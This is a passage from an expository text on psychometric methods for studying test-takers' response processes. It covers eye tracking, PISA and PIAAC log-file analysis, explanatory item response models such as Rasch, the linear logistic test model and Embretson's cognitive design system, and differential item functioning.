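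These differences fit the intended interpretation, but gaze improved the predictions only modestly. Precision, the share of predictions of each kind that were right, averaged .64 without the gaze measures and .75 with them. But the full model predicted about 77 per cent of responses correctly, while predicting that every answer was correct would have been right for about 75 per cent, a difference of around four responses in a test set of about 200. The responses were also split at random, so the same students appeared in both the training and test sets, and the test does not show how well the model would work for new students.

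Yaneva and colleagues, who all worked for the Board, note that if successful students had gone straight to the options, this would have seriously undermined the interpretation of the scores. They caution that finding the opposite removes one objection but does not prove that students reason like doctors. They also do not present it as advice to read the stem first, since students who do so may succeed because they already know the disease. *Using Eye-Tracking Data to Examine Response Processes in Digital Competence Assessment* (2025) studied another kind of test and likewise found nothing in successful test-takers' gaze that undermined the intended interpretation.

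For each of ten English items, Akbaş and colleagues grouped 159 trainee teachers by the average time they spent looking at each line and option. They found a fast and a slow group on five items, and a moderate group as well on the other five. Fast trainees were generally right more often, the opposite of what rapid guessing would produce. But the averages don't include the order in which trainees looked at the lines and options, so they can't show whether fast trainees solved the item before looking at the options or eliminated options quickly.

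### What gaze and speech each miss

*Comparing Eye-Tracking and Verbal Reports in L2 Reading Process Research* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compares the two methods for people reading in a second language. Two of the researchers and a colleague first judged which of 47 reading strategies could be identified from eye-tracking records without a verbal report. They chose 13, including skimming, rereading, reading the questions before the passage and changing an answer. They left out predictions, the use of background knowledge and reasons for a choice. They relied on expert judgement and did not check it against real records. The list of 47 came from verbal reports, so it probably favours strategies that people can describe.

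In a second study, 36 Chinese university students used a word bank to fill blanks in English passages. Seventeen had their eyes tracked, nine thought aloud, and ten explained each choice immediately after making it. The researchers illustrate the differences with an easy blank, "celebrating the _____ festivals", whose answer was "traditional".

A strong student in the eye-tracking group read up to the blank and scanned down the word bank. She then went back to read the word after the blank, "festivals", and moved straight to "traditional" in the word bank. Yang and colleagues suggest that she had expected a noun until she saw "festivals". The gaze record shows the exact order of events, but the researchers inferred the explanation. They learned only from what she said afterwards that she had relied mainly on the meaning of the two words together.

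A weaker student who thought aloud said that the blank needed an adjective and that Thanksgiving was a traditional festival. His remarks also showed that he had mistaken "lamb" for "lame", which would have been very hard to discover from his gaze. But he didn't mention his quick search through the word bank. The researchers chose one blank and compared students of very different ability, so the example shows what kinds of information each method can miss, but not how much it misses.

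Eye tracking gave the students no extra task, but 13 of the 17 said it also had some negative effect on them, usually a small one. Eight of the nine who thought aloud said the same of thinking aloud. The strong student wrote that she had tried not to look at any word for too long or to look away from the screen, so her recorded eye movements may differ from those in her normal reading. The researchers did not check the students' impressions against their performance.

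A replay-cued report combines eye tracking with a verbal report. The student watches a replay of her gaze as a moving dot on the item and describes what she was thinking. Seeing the dot return to "festivals" might remind her why she went back, or only prompt her to guess at the reason. *Eye-tracking L2 students taking online multiple-choice reading tests* combined eye tracking with recall of this general kind. Lindner and colleagues also collected cued reports but did not include them in their article.

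### Who and what the laboratory leaves out

Eye tracking works best when people sit still and the whole item fits on the screen. Von Gugelberg's participants kept their heads in a rest. Yaneva and colleagues left out long items with images or very large tables so that nobody had to scroll. They also accepted only native speakers of English and screened out people with certain eye conditions. These precautions are sensible in a small study, but the language requirement excludes English learners, who are among the students for whom process evidence matters most.

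Some eye-tracking recordings fail. Lindner and colleagues lost four of their 30 students to poor or missing data. In von Gugelberg's study of 319 people, calibration failed for seven and another 11 had no usable pattern of fixations. Calibration can also drift when someone moves. Von Gugelberg checked the records for drift and shifted misplaced fixations to more plausible positions, which takes some judgement about where the person was looking.

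Eye trackers have some error even after a good calibration. In Lindner and colleagues' study, the error was as high as 0.64 degrees, or about 8 millimetres on a screen 70 centimetres away. With an error of that size, researchers can still tell which of several well-spaced options a test-taker is looking at, but they could assign a fixation to the wrong line of a closely spaced passage.

Testing many measures also risks false positives. If a researcher tested 119 measures separately at the usual 5 per cent level and none was related to success, about six would still appear significant. Yaneva and colleagues guarded against this by testing their model on responses not used to train it. Researchers with too few responses for that can choose one or two measures in advance, based on the eye movements each strategy should produce on the item.

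## Records of actions in interactive tasks: PISA and PIAAC

A computer-based test can record every test-taker's clicks, keystrokes and page views, along with their times, whereas an eye tracker follows one person at a time. Researchers call these records process data, or log-file data. For the algebra item 3(x − 2) = x + 8, the log may contain only a click on D. Interactive tasks, in which people have to search, sort or experiment on the screen, produce much longer logs.

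Much of this research uses two surveys run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). The Programme for International Student Assessment (PISA) tests 15-year-olds, and the Programme for the International Assessment of Adult Competencies (PIAAC) tests people aged 16 to 65. PIAAC's first cycle, which began in 2011, included problems that people solved with simulated web pages, email and spreadsheets.

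### From clicks to a claim about strategy

Suppose a student has to find out what the three controls on an air conditioner do. She moves the controls, presses "apply" and sees the temperature and humidity. All three controls start at 0, with readings of 20°C and 50 per cent, and the readings depend only on the current settings. An invented log of her work might look like this:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
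| 0:00 | Task appears |
| 0:18 | Top control moved to 2 |
| 0:20 | Apply: 24°C, 50% |
| 0:31 | Top control moved to 0 |
| 0:33 | Middle control moved to 2 |
| 0:35 | Apply: 20°C, 60% |
| 0:48 | Bottom control moved to 2 |
| 0:50 | Apply: 22°C, 60% |
| 1:10 | Answer submitted |

Real logs are untidier. Before analysing them, researchers have to correct timestamps, remove duplicate entries and merge events that belong to one action.

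The next step is to turn events into indicators. For PIAAC, the OECD has used the total time on an item, the time before the first action and the time between the last action and the final answer. Here these are 70, 18 and 20 seconds. (The OECD does not define the last one for PIAAC's problem-solving tasks.)

An indicator can also describe a strategy. One way to explore the air conditioner is to vary one thing at a time, which means changing a single control while holding the others constant. Any change in the readings must then come from that control. Whether this student did so on each of her three trials depends on how the researcher defines it:

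| Exactly one control must differ from | First trial | Second trial | Third trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| The starting settings | Yes | Yes | No |
| The settings just before | Yes | No | Yes |
| Any earlier settings, including the starting ones | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The last definition is the fairest here because the student can work out what each control does by comparing her second trial with the starting readings and her third trial with her second. But if a control that stayed on kept heating the room, this definition would be too lenient, because the readings would also depend on her earlier actions.

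A researcher might now claim that the student knows how to run a controlled experiment. Zumbo and colleagues report that Goldhammer and others (2021) distinguished low-level features of a log, such as clicks, from high-level interpretations, such as strategies. To justify the high-level claim, the researcher could check whether students who meet the definition also explore other tasks this way or describe such a plan when they think aloud.

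### Varying one control at a time in PISA 2012

*Computer-generated log-file analyses as a window into students' minds* (Greiff, Wüstenberg and Avvisati, 2015) examines Climate Control, a PISA 2012 task that resembles the invented one. Students who varied one control at a time did better on the task and on the PISA problem-solving test as a whole. Across countries, use of this strategy was also related to average performance.

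The link with success on Climate Control is unsurprising, because isolating each control is the easiest way to find out what it does. The link with the whole test is better evidence that the indicator reflects a more general skill, although students who try harder might both explore more carefully and do better on other problems. The comparison between countries is the weakest evidence, because countries differ in many other ways, and it does not show that teaching the strategy would raise a country's score.

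Students with similar overall scores can also differ in how well they explore. The OECD's *Are 15-Year-Olds Creative Problem-solvers?* reports that students in Brazil, Ireland, Korea and the United States were strongest on problems that required them to explore and use feedback, compared with students elsewhere who performed similarly overall.

### Why more time can go with success or failure

Goldhammer, Naumann and colleagues (2014), in *The time on task effect in reading and problem solving is moderated*, used data from 1,020 adults in PIAAC's 2010 field test in Germany to examine when spending longer on a task goes with success and when it goes with failure. The test had no overall time limit. In one reading task, people had to find the latest arrival time in a list of preschool rules. The problem-solving tasks involved work such as searching for jobs online.

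Their basic model was:

log-odds of success = constant + person's skill + task's easiness + effect × log of time

A positive effect means that longer times are associated with success, after adjusting for the person's general skill and the task's difficulty. The average effect was −0.61 for reading and +0.56 for problem solving. If the model uses natural logarithms, taking twice as long on an average task was associated with odds of success about a third lower in reading and about 50% higher in problem solving.

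Goldhammer and colleagues attribute the opposite signs to how much of the work is automatic. Practised readers recognise words and connect sentences with little effort, so they usually answer easy questions quickly, and if they take a long time, something has probably gone wrong. Problem solving requires people to plan steps and check results, and those who hurry may leave steps out.

The reading tasks were also much easier. A person of average skill had about a 65 per cent chance of solving an average reading task, but a 33 per cent chance of solving an average problem-solving task. Within each subject, the effect of time was more positive for harder tasks and for less skilled people. The table shows the estimated effects for two contrasting cases.

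| | Skilled person, easy task | Less skilled person, hard task |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | −1.90 | +0.55 |
| Problem solving | −0.62 | +1.69 |

The sign therefore depends on how routine the task is for that person, and not just on whether it involves reading or problem solving.

Goldhammer and colleagues also examined a single task called Job Search. People started from a page of search results and had to bookmark the sites that required neither registration nor a fee. Two of the five sites qualified. Among 182 people, total time had no significant relation to success, but time on certain pages did. People who spent longer on the two correct sites did better, while those who spent longer on the results page, which had no information about fees or registration, did worse. Time on the three other sites made no significant difference.

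This supports the idea that time helps when people spend it on the right part of a problem. But people who never opened the correct sites spent no time on them and had little chance of success, which could explain some of the relation.

Goldhammer and colleagues acknowledge that motivation could also explain the effect. People who give up quickly on hard tasks have short times and wrong answers, which produces a positive effect of time even if careful work makes no difference. The researchers moved extreme times closer to the average but did not remove the answers with those times, so some of the effect may come from rapid guessing.

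In *Validating test score interpretations using time information*, Engelhardt and Goldhammer (2019) tested the explanation based on automatic skills more directly, in a follow-up study of the German PIAAC sample. Skill in quickly accessing word meanings affected the relation between speed and ability in reading but not in a test of number series, as expected if fluent reading depends on that skill. Perceptual speed, measured separately, affected the relation for number series but not for reading. This contrast makes it less likely that general quickness or effort explains both results.

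### Counting short strings of actions

Time on task does not show the order in which people did things. One way to analyse order is to use n-grams, which come from text analysis. An n-gram is a run of *n* neighbouring words in a text, or of *n* neighbouring actions in a log.

One PIAAC task asked people to find a person's ID number in a spreadsheet and send it by email. A simplified log might read:

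Start, Sort, OK, Email, Send

This sequence contains five single actions (unigrams), four pairs (bigrams) and three triples (trigrams). The pair "Sort, OK" shows the person completed a sort, while "Sort, Cancel" would show she opened the sorting menu and left without sorting.

Common actions are of little use for telling people apart. Liao, He and Jiao (2019), in *Mapping Background Variables With Sequential Patterns in Problem-Solving Environments*, therefore give each n-gram a weight of log(*N*/*s*), where *N* is the number of people and *s* is the number whose logs contain it. "Start" gets a weight of zero because everyone performs it. With natural logarithms, an action that a tenth of people perform gets 2.3. They also reduce the influence of repetition, so that five clicks on "Cancel" count as 1 + log 5, or about 2.6, instead of 5.

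The researcher then looks for n-grams that distinguish successful people from unsuccessful ones. Leaving the weights aside, suppose 700 people solve a task and 300 do not. Of these, 350 solvers and 50 others use "Sort, OK". If sorting were unrelated to success, about 280 solvers and 120 others would have used it. The chi-square statistic, which measures how far the actual numbers are from those expected, is about 97. It would be zero for an n-gram used by the same proportion of each group. The researcher ranks all the n-grams by this statistic and examines those at the top.

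*Identifying Feature Sequences from Process Data in Problem-Solving Items with N-Grams* (He and von Davier, 2015) found that successful and unsuccessful people had significantly different action patterns, and that these patterns were consistent across countries. A second statistic picked out largely the same n-grams. *Exploring Sequence-Based Approaches Using Process Data in Large-Scale Assessments* (He, 2019) gives details of the ID-number task, which 3,926 people attempted in the United States, the Netherlands and Japan. About 70 per cent of them solved it.

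Successful respondents tended to use the search and sort tools, which He interprets as a sign that they had a clear subgoal. Unsuccessful respondents clicked "Cancel" and "Help" more often and saved their work for no apparent reason. Some people went straight from "Start" to "Next" without attempting the task.

The link between the tools and success isn't very informative, since searching and sorting are the obvious ways to find one person in a large spreadsheet. The method is more useful for wrong answers, because it can separate people who skipped the task from those who tried and failed. It can also reveal problems with the task. Respondents in Japan made errors involving the space between a person's first and last names, so some may have chosen a sensible method and failed because of how they typed the name. A later chapter, *Analyzing Process Data from Problem-Solving Items with N-Grams*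 (He and von Davier, 2016), also reports that the logs helped detect possible mistakes in item development.

*Exploring latent states of problem-solving competence using hidden Markov model* applied a hidden Markov model to two PIAAC tasks. In such a model, people move between unobserved states, each of which makes certain actions more likely. Among US respondents, those who solved both tasks used efficient tools more often, while unsuccessful ones tended to do less and hesitate more. Because the results were similar on both tasks, the pattern is less likely to be specific to one screen layout.

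### Comparing people with an expert's route

Dividing a log into short strings can hide connections between actions that are far apart. *Leveraging Process Data in Large-Scale Educational Assessments with Sequence Mining* (He, 2022) describes this drawback and an alternative that keeps the whole sequence. Experts write down efficient routes to the solution in advance, and software finds the longest series of actions that appears in the same order in both the log and an expert's route, even if other actions come in between.

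In one of He's examples, the respondent took 25 actions, including opening "Help" and another menu before finding the sorting command. An expert's route using that command had nine steps, and all nine appeared in the log in the right order. Two indicators describe the result:

- Similarity is the number of matching actions divided by the length of the expert's route: 9/9 = 1.
- Efficiency is the number of matching actions divided by the length of the respondent's log: 9/25 = 0.36.

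The respondent followed the intended route, but with many detours. Only six actions matched an 11-step route that used the search box, for a similarity of 0.55. All six were general actions, such as starting the task and opening the email page, so the score does not show that the respondent partly used the search method.

The OECD's *Using process data to understand adults' problem-solving behaviour* applied this method to compare people across several PIAAC tasks. Because the experts choose the routes beforehand, the results are easier to interpret than patterns found in the data. But someone who finds a good route that the experts missed will get a low similarity score.

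### When the same clicks come from different thoughts

The main objection to all these methods is that people can perform the same actions for different reasons. The student with the air conditioner may have planned a controlled comparison. She may also have worked down the screen, moving one control at a time because that was the least effort, or followed a routine from science lessons without understanding it. The log would be the same in all three cases. (Logs of the actions of AI agents raise a similar problem.)

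The indicator can also miss good reasoning. Suppose another student turns on the top and middle controls together, then the top and bottom, then the middle and bottom. No trial differs from an earlier one by a single control, so she gets no credit for the strategy. But if the effects of the controls are additive, she can still calculate each effect from her three sets of readings.

The time and number of actions someone takes are also hard to interpret, because someone who finishes quickly with few actions may be efficient or may have given up. A study by He compared 1,337 adults in the United States on seven PIAAC tasks. About 37 per cent were above the median for both time and number of actions on at least four tasks, and 36 per cent were below both medians on at least four. The distribution of problem-solving proficiency had two peaks in each of these groups, which suggests that each contained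 both stronger and weaker problem solvers.

Even detailed patterns of actions may be weak evidence about an individual. He and two colleagues grouped 16,957 students from 69 countries by the order in which they visited the pages of a PISA 2018 reading task. The four groups had average reading scores between 574 and 599, but the standard deviation within each group was between 72 and 85 points. Many students in the lowest-scoring group must therefore have scored higher than many in the highest-scoring one.

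One reply is to base indicators on a theory, such as the theory that students who vary one control at a time should understand the system better. As with a coding scheme, choosing the indicator in advance is a fairer test than searching thousands of n-grams and then explaining the top-ranked ones. But the researcher can't tell from the theory whether a particular student had a plan or was just working down the screen.

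A better-designed task might show whether a student understands the comparison or is simply working down the screen. Zumbo and colleagues distinguish between process data that are a by-product of a test and process data that the test's designers planned to collect. For the air conditioner, the designers could show the readings with the top control already turned up and allow only two more trials. A student who understands the comparison should test the middle and bottom controls, while one who is working down the screen will probably waste a trial on the top control. For the PISA 2025 assessment Learning in the Digital World, developers similarly planned from the start to use students' actions as evidence of how they manage their own learning.

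Researchers can also ask a small sample of people to think aloud while the computer records their actions. Goldhammer and colleagues recommend combining large-scale logs with think-aloud sessions or eye tracking. One person would code the transcripts for strategies without seeing the results from the logs, and the researchers would then compare the codes with those results. This should work better for indicators based on the order of actions than for those based on time, because thinking aloud tends to slow people down.

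As in a cognitive laboratory, a small sample can reveal a serious fault but gives only a rough estimate of how common it is. If the transcripts showed that nine of 12 students had deliberately varied one control at a time, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the share of all such students who did so deliberately would run from about 43 to 95 per cent.

Researchers also need to repeat these checks when a test changes. In PIAAC's second cycle, participants worked on tablets, and a test of adaptive problem solving replaced the earlier problem-solving test. Conditions in the new test can change during a task. GESIS, a German social science institute, lists example tasks such as planning a train journey and finding a date that suits most of a group of friends. An indicator that worked for sorting a spreadsheet with a mouse may not work for these tasks.

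## Predicting an item's difficulty from the mental steps it requires

Researchers can also study response processes without watching or questioning test takers. If a theory of how people solve a type of item is right, features that add mental steps should make the items harder and slower to solve. Researchers can test this with only the items' features and the answers and response times from an ordinary test session.

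Suppose the algebra test includes three equations that all have the solution 7:

- 2x = 14
- 3x − 6 = x + 8
- 3(x − 2) = x + 8

A student who rearranges has to divide in the first equation, collect terms and divide in the second, and multiply out the bracket before doing both in the third. Each extra step is another chance to make a mistake. For a student who tries the options, the last two equations are about equally hard, because testing 7 takes one multiplication and one subtraction on the left side of either. If the bracket makes the third equation clearly harder than the second, many students are probably rearranging. If it doesn't, they may be substituting, or they may multiply out so reliably that the extra step adds only time.

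This is evidence about what Embretson called construct representation. Yang and Embretson, in *Construct Validity and Cognitive Diagnostic Assessment*, list three ways to get this evidence: experiments that vary the items, mathematical models of performance, and eye tracking.

### The Rasch model and the linear logistic test model

The mathematical models usually start from the Rasch model, which places people and items on the same scale:

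P = e^(θ − β) / (1 + e^(θ − β))

As in the model for rapid guessing, P is the probability of a correct answer and θ is the person's ability. β is the item's difficulty. Someone whose ability equals the item's difficulty has an even chance of answering correctly. The Rasch model is the simpler of the two because it assumes that all items distinguish equally well between stronger and weaker people and that nobody succeeds by guessing.

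The Rasch model gives each item a difficulty but doesn't explain it. In 1973, Gerhard Fischer added an explanation with the linear logistic test model, in which difficulty is a constant plus the weighted sum of the item's features:

β = c + q₁η₁ + q₂η₂ + …

- c is the constant.
- q is the item's score on a feature, such as the number of rules it contains.
- η (eta) is the weight of that feature, or how much difficulty each unit of it adds.

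In a matrix test like Raven's, the figures in an item follow one or more rules. Some items also require abstract correspondences, such as matching a shape in one cell with a blank in another. Suppose the constant is −1.5, each rule adds 0.6 to the difficulty, and each abstract correspondence adds 0.9. An item with three rules and one abstract correspondence then has a difficulty of −1.5 + 3 × 0.6 + 0.9 = 1.2. A person with an ability of 0.2 is one unit below that, so their chance of success is e^(−1) / (1 + e^(−1)), or about .27. The table gives the same person's chances on other items.

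| Rules | Abstract correspondences | Difficulty | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −0.9 | .75 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.3 | .48 |
| 3 | 1 | 1.2 | .27 |
| 4 | 1 | 1.8 | .17 |

The researcher estimates the two weights from people's answers. She can then use them, with the constant, to predict the difficulty of an item that nobody has tried.

A researcher can also include a feature that shouldn't affect difficulty, such as the length of the text in a mathematics item. A large weight for that feature would suggest construct-irrelevant variance.

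The model assumes that each step stays equally hard throughout the test. This assumption fails when people get better at spotting a rule after meeting it several times. *A Bayesian Generalized Explanatory Item Response Model to Account for Learning* presents models that allow for such learning.

### Embretson's cognitive design system

In 1998, Embretson turned this reasoning into a procedure for designing tests, the cognitive design system. She describes its use for matrix items in a later chapter, *Measuring Human Intelligence with Artificial Intelligence*. The main steps are:

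1. Process theory: the researcher starts from a theory of how people solve the items. Embretson used one that Carpenter, Just and Shell published in 1990. It held that people find the rules one at a time by comparing figures, and have to remember the rules they have found while they look for the next.
2. Item features: the researcher chooses features that should make these processes harder. Carpenter and colleagues' theory suggested the number of rules and the abstractness of the correspondences. Embretson added three that might make the figures harder to take in, which were whether shapes lay on top of each other (overlay), merged (fusion) or changed form (distortion).
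3. Model fitting: the researcher scores existing items on these features and checks how well the scores predict difficulty and response time.
4. Revision: the researcher builds new items that combine the features in a planned way, tests them and re-estimates the weights. This step is necessary because features of existing items tend to occur together. In existing matrix items, for example, the way the shapes are displayed is related to the number of rules, so a researcher cannot easily tell which one makes an item hard.
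5. Generation: a computer program produces items from blueprints called structures. A structure fixes the rules and the layout, and the program picks the shapes at random. The weights give each new item a predicted difficulty.

For the third step, Embretson used Raven's Advanced Progressive Matrices to compare two versions of the theory. One used the number of rules and their abstractness. The other used a measure of memory load, assuming that people try simple rules first and must remember which ones they have ruled out. Both also included the three perceptual features. Their fits were .79 and .81, so if these are correlations, they explained about 62 and 66 per cent of the variance in difficulty. The data therefore supported the general theory but gave little reason to prefer either version.

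Embretson then built 150 new items, five from each of 30 structures. Both versions predicted the difficulty of the new items nearly as well as that of Raven's items, and also predicted response times. This is better evidence for the theory than the results on Raven's items, because she designed the new items to vary the features. The rules mattered much more than the perceptual features.

Goldhammer, Naumann and Greiff (2015) also found that items with more rules were harder when 230 people took a computerised version of Raven's test. Slower answers were generally more likely to be wrong, but this relationship was weaker for items with more rules, as it was for harder tasks in PIAAC.

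### What the generated items showed

Embretson later analyzed 90 of these items, comparing three ways of accounting for their difficulty and discrimination. The fit index is 0 for a model in which all items are alike, and its values are comparable in size to a correlation.

| What the model uses | Fit |
|---|---|
| The five features | .74 |
| The 30 structures | .94 |
| Separate values for each item | 1.00 |

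Items with the same structure were almost equally hard, even though they used different shapes, so a developer can predict a new item's difficulty very well from other items with the same structure. But the five features left out much of what made one structure harder than another.

The estimated weights were 0.72 for each rule and 0.78 for abstractness, as the theory predicts. However, fusion and distortion had negative weights (−0.75 and −0.37), which would mean that merged or distorted shapes made an item easier, and it is hard to see what step they would save. Embretson had not varied these features within structures, so they may have occurred more often in structures that were easier for other reasons. Diehl and Embretson later varied them within structures by combining eight structures with eight perceptual designs to make 64 items. The perceptual features again had much less effect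 than the rules.

Fusion, distortion and overlay also lowered the items' discrimination, meaning success depended less on the ability the test measures. Embretson notes that without fusion and distortion, perception would have little influence on the scores. Such a model can therefore help a developer improve a test as well as interpret it.

Predicting difficulty from mental steps could reduce the cost of developing a test. Embretson says 30 to 50 per cent of conventionally written items typically fail when developers try them out. She hoped a computer would eventually create each item during the test to suit the person taking it, although nobody had tried this with matrix items when she wrote the chapter.

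Luo and Yang (2024), in *Efficiency of computerized adaptive testing with a cognitively designed item bank*, simulated adaptive tests that used predicted item difficulties instead of measured ones. These tests needed only a few more items to estimate ability equally well, and the number of extra items fell when the features explained more of the difficulty. But the simulated features affected difficulty as the model assumed, apart from random error, so a test built on the wrong features might do worse.

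### How good a fit has to be

Statistical tests almost always find that the linear logistic test model fits worse than the Rasch model, because a few features rarely account for all of an item's difficulty. Researchers therefore look at the correlation between the difficulties the features predict and those from the Rasch model. In *A Method of Q-Matrix Validation for the Linear Logistic Test Model*, Baghaei and Hohensinn (2017) asked how high this correlation would be if the features were unrelated to difficulty.

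They used two English tests for which researchers had already proposed lists of mental processes. For each test, they replaced the processes with random features 1,000 times at each of five settings.

| | Listening test | Reading test |
|---|---|---|
| Items | 23 | 17 |
| Proposed processes | 6 | 5 |
| Correlation with the proposed processes | .85 | .72 |
| Average correlation with random features | about .50 | about .54 |
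| Correlation that 5% of random sets exceeded | about .71 | about .77 |

The listening model did better than nearly all the random models, but the reading model did not, although .72 might look like a strong result.

Random features do so well because there are so few items. In an ordinary regression, the share of the variance that random features explain is, on average, the number of features divided by one less than the number of items. For the reading test this is 5/16, or 31 per cent, which corresponds to a correlation of about .56.

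Baghaei and Hohensinn also kept the proposed processes but deliberately assigned some of them to the wrong items. When two to seven of the 23 listening items had wrong assignments, the correlation still averaged .82. On the reading test, some of the wrong assignments fitted better than the original. A high correlation is therefore weak evidence that the theory is right about any particular item.

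The model also assumes that the effects of the features add up, which may not suit a theory in which one failed step prevents a solution. If a person has a .8 chance of handling each of three rules and needs all three, the chance of success is .8 × .8 × .8, or .51. Preuß and Preckel (2025), in *Using Cognitive Diagnostic Models to Evaluate the Two-Process Theory of Matrix Reasoning*, argue that Carpenter and colleagues' theory implies that the chances multiply in this way. They compared the linear logistic test model with a multiplicative one by reanalysing 633 people's answers to a matrix test built for an earlier study. The participants came from schools and clubs for the intellectually gifted.

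On 18 items, the difficulties predicted by the additive model correlated .91 with the actual difficulties, compared with .70 for the multiplicative model. In a separate online sample, the correlations were .89 and .73. Preuß and Preckel conclude that the rules and the visual design of the figures may contribute to difficulty independently.

The additive model's advantage is probably real, since both models used the same features and a regression analysis gave the same pattern. But the .91 is less impressive than it looks. The items were built from five kinds of rule and four design principles. If each counts as a feature, there are nine, and nine random features would explain about half of the variance among 18 items. The online sample doesn't remove this concern, because those people answered the same items. Testing the weights on new items would be more convincing.

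### Understanding a passage and choosing an answer

Researchers can easily count the features of a matrix item, but they have to find a way to measure what makes a reading passage hard. Embretson and Wetzel (1987), in *Component latent trait models for paragraph comprehension tests*, divided answering a comprehension item into understanding the text and deciding on a response. They predicted difficulty best when they used features of both stages, and they found that the stages drew on different abilities.

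Gorin and Embretson (2006), in *Item Difficulty Modeling of Paragraph Comprehension Items*, studied items from the Graduate Record Examination (GRE), a US test for admission to graduate school. Features of the response decision contributed significantly to difficulty, but features of the text did not. A decision feature would be, for example, how closely the wording of the correct option matches the passage.

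This result counts against the claim that harder items on such a test contain harder reading. It does not show that people could answer without understanding the passage, because they usually need to understand it to judge the options. The passages may also have been too similar for their differences to matter, since they were all meant for people applying to graduate school. A developer could test the claim directly by pairing the same questions with easier and harder versions of a passage.

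### When people solve the same items differently

Using a single set of weights means assuming that everyone solves the items the same way. In *Understanding examinees' item responses through cognitive modeling of response accuracy*, Embretson (2023) dropped this assumption for a spatial test that 748 young adults took. Each of the 28 items showed an unfolded cube with a figure on every side, and people had to choose the picture of the folded cube.

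According to the theory, an item should be harder if a person has to rotate the cube further to match the picture or carry more surfaces mentally while folding it. A program generated items with every combination of three rotations and three numbers of surfaces.

Embretson first used a statistical model to find groups of people that differed in which items they found hard. She then checked how the two features affected accuracy and response time within each group.

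| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Group 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | High | Moderate | Very low | High |
| Effect of rotation on difficulty | None | Only on some items | Very small | Strong |
| Rotation affects response time | No | No | No | Yes |
| Number of surfaces affects response time | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Scores related to verbal ability | Yes | No | No | No |
| Embretson's interpretation | Verbal strategy | Mixture, including guessing | Mostly guessing | Spatial strategy |

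People in the first group probably kept track in words of where each figure was, while those in the fourth probably folded the cube mentally. The two groups did about equally well, so their scores alone would not have distinguished them. With a single set of weights for everyone, rotation would have appeared to make the items moderately harder, which was true of neither group. Embretson concludes that if people can solve the items verbally, the scores should be interpreted as measuring how well people solve spatial problems, which they may do without thinking spatially.

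The response times make these interpretations more convincing, because rotation slowed only the group that seemed to be rotating. But nobody asked the test-takers what they were doing, and the number of groups was partly a matter of judgement, since one statistical criterion supported three groups and others supported five. Having a few people from each group think aloud would be a useful check.

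Embretson analysed accuracy and time separately because she thought some groups might be too small for models that combine the two. The relation between an item's difficulty and the time spent on it also varied widely from person to person.

Adding strategies and steps to a model makes it more realistic but can limit what a researcher can conclude from it. Yang and Embretson give the example of a computer tutor for the programming language LISP. Its detailed rules accounted for 80 per cent of students' errors, but conclusions based on the rules applied only to a very narrow situation.

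### Predicting difficulty without a theory

Developers can predict an item's difficulty without knowing how people solve it, for example by changing the surface details of an existing item. In a 2002 study, Bejar and colleagues produced new GRE mathematics items this way. The new versions were similar in difficulty and took about the same time. The method saves field testing, but it carries over the original item's difficulty without explaining it.

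A developer can also use a language model to predict difficulty, either by giving it the text of an item and asking it directly how hard students will find it, or by training it on items whose difficulty is already known. Direct estimates can be badly wrong, as GPT-4.1's were for the chemistry students in Borchers and colleagues' experiment.

A better model might correctly predict the difficulty of every item on the algebra test because it has learned that long questions, unfamiliar words and topics taught late in school are associated with wrong answers. Its predictions could be equally accurate whether students rearrange the equations or try each answer option, so they would not show which method students use. Asking the model to explain its predictions would not reliably show this either, because its explanation might be inaccurate.

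The linear logistic test model has the opposite strength. It may predict less accurately, but its weights are claims about particular features that a researcher can test. If the weight for a bracket is 0.5, adding brackets to a new set of equations should raise their difficulty by about that much. (Researchers can vary the features of benchmark items in the same way to study language models.)

Researchers can also combine the two approaches. Scoring the features of reading items by hand is slow, so a researcher could have a language model do it and then estimate the weights from students' answers. The model would only score the features, so the theory could still be tested. The researcher would need to compare the model's scores with those of trained people, since a systematic mistake in scoring a feature would distort that feature's weight.

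## Using interviews to explain why an item is harder for one group

An item's difficulty can depend on who is answering as well as on the steps it requires. Suppose the algebra test also includes this item, without answer options:

> A taxi charges a flat fee of $4 plus $2 a mile. How far can you go for $18?

The answer is 7 miles. A student who is still learning English may not know what a flat fee is. If she ignores the fee and divides 18 by 2, she gets 9, even if she could easily solve 2x + 4 = 18.

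### Equal scores, unequal chances

If native speakers of English solve this item more often than English learners, the reason may be the wording, or it may be that the native speakers know more algebra. Differential item functioning (DIF) is a difference between groups in success on an item among people of equal overall ability. *Differential Item Functioning* (Wallin and Huang, 2026) contrasts DIF with impact, which is a difference between the groups in the ability itself; either can occur without the other.

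The Mantel-Haenszel method compares people of equal ability by matching them on their total test scores. Mantel and Haenszel published it in 1959 for medical research, and Holland and Thayer applied it to test items in 1988. At each score level, the researcher calculates each group's odds of success by dividing the number of right answers by the number of wrong ones. The table shows invented results for 900 students.

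| Total score | Native speakers: right / wrong | English learners: right / wrong | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 40 / 60 | 50 / 150 | 2 |
| Middle | 100 / 50 | 75 / 75 | 2 |
| High | 150 / 50 | 60 / 40 | 2 |

Overall, 64 per cent of native speakers and 41 per cent of English learners solve the item, a gap of 23 percentage points. Among students at the same score level, the gap is 15 to 17 points. The overall gap is larger because a larger share of English learners have low scores.

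Real odds ratios vary from level to level, so the method pools them. *Analyzing Process Data from Computer-Based Assessments* (2026) gives the formula, which in words is:

pooled odds ratio = sum of (native speakers right × English learners wrong / all students at that level) / sum of (native speakers wrong × English learners right / all students at that level)

Here this is (20 + 25 + 20) / (10 + 12.5 + 10) = 2.

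The Educational Testing Service (ETS), a large US testing organisation, converts this ratio to its delta scale of item difficulty by multiplying its natural logarithm by −2.35. A ratio of 2 becomes −2.35 × 0.693, or about −1.63, and the minus sign means the item is harder for the English learners. Ignoring the sign, ETS treats values between 1 and 1.5 as medium and values above 1.5 as large, provided the result is statistically reliable. At −1.63, if a native speaker has an even chance of solving the item, an English learner with the same total score has a one in three chance.

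### What a flag leaves open

The method flags the taxi item but doesn't show that the phrase "flat fee" is the problem. English learners might also have less experience with taxis, or their schools might teach this kind of problem later.

The group named in the analysis may not be the relevant one. *Measuring student understanding in quantum computing* (2026) compares students by gender and race without adjusting for their degree subject. The researchers acknowledge that an apparent gender difference could therefore reflect a difference in subject, though they found only weak relationships between gender and subject. Wallin and Huang also cite Cohen and Bolt (2005), who showed that the people for whom an item works differently may overlap only weakly with the group the researcher compared.

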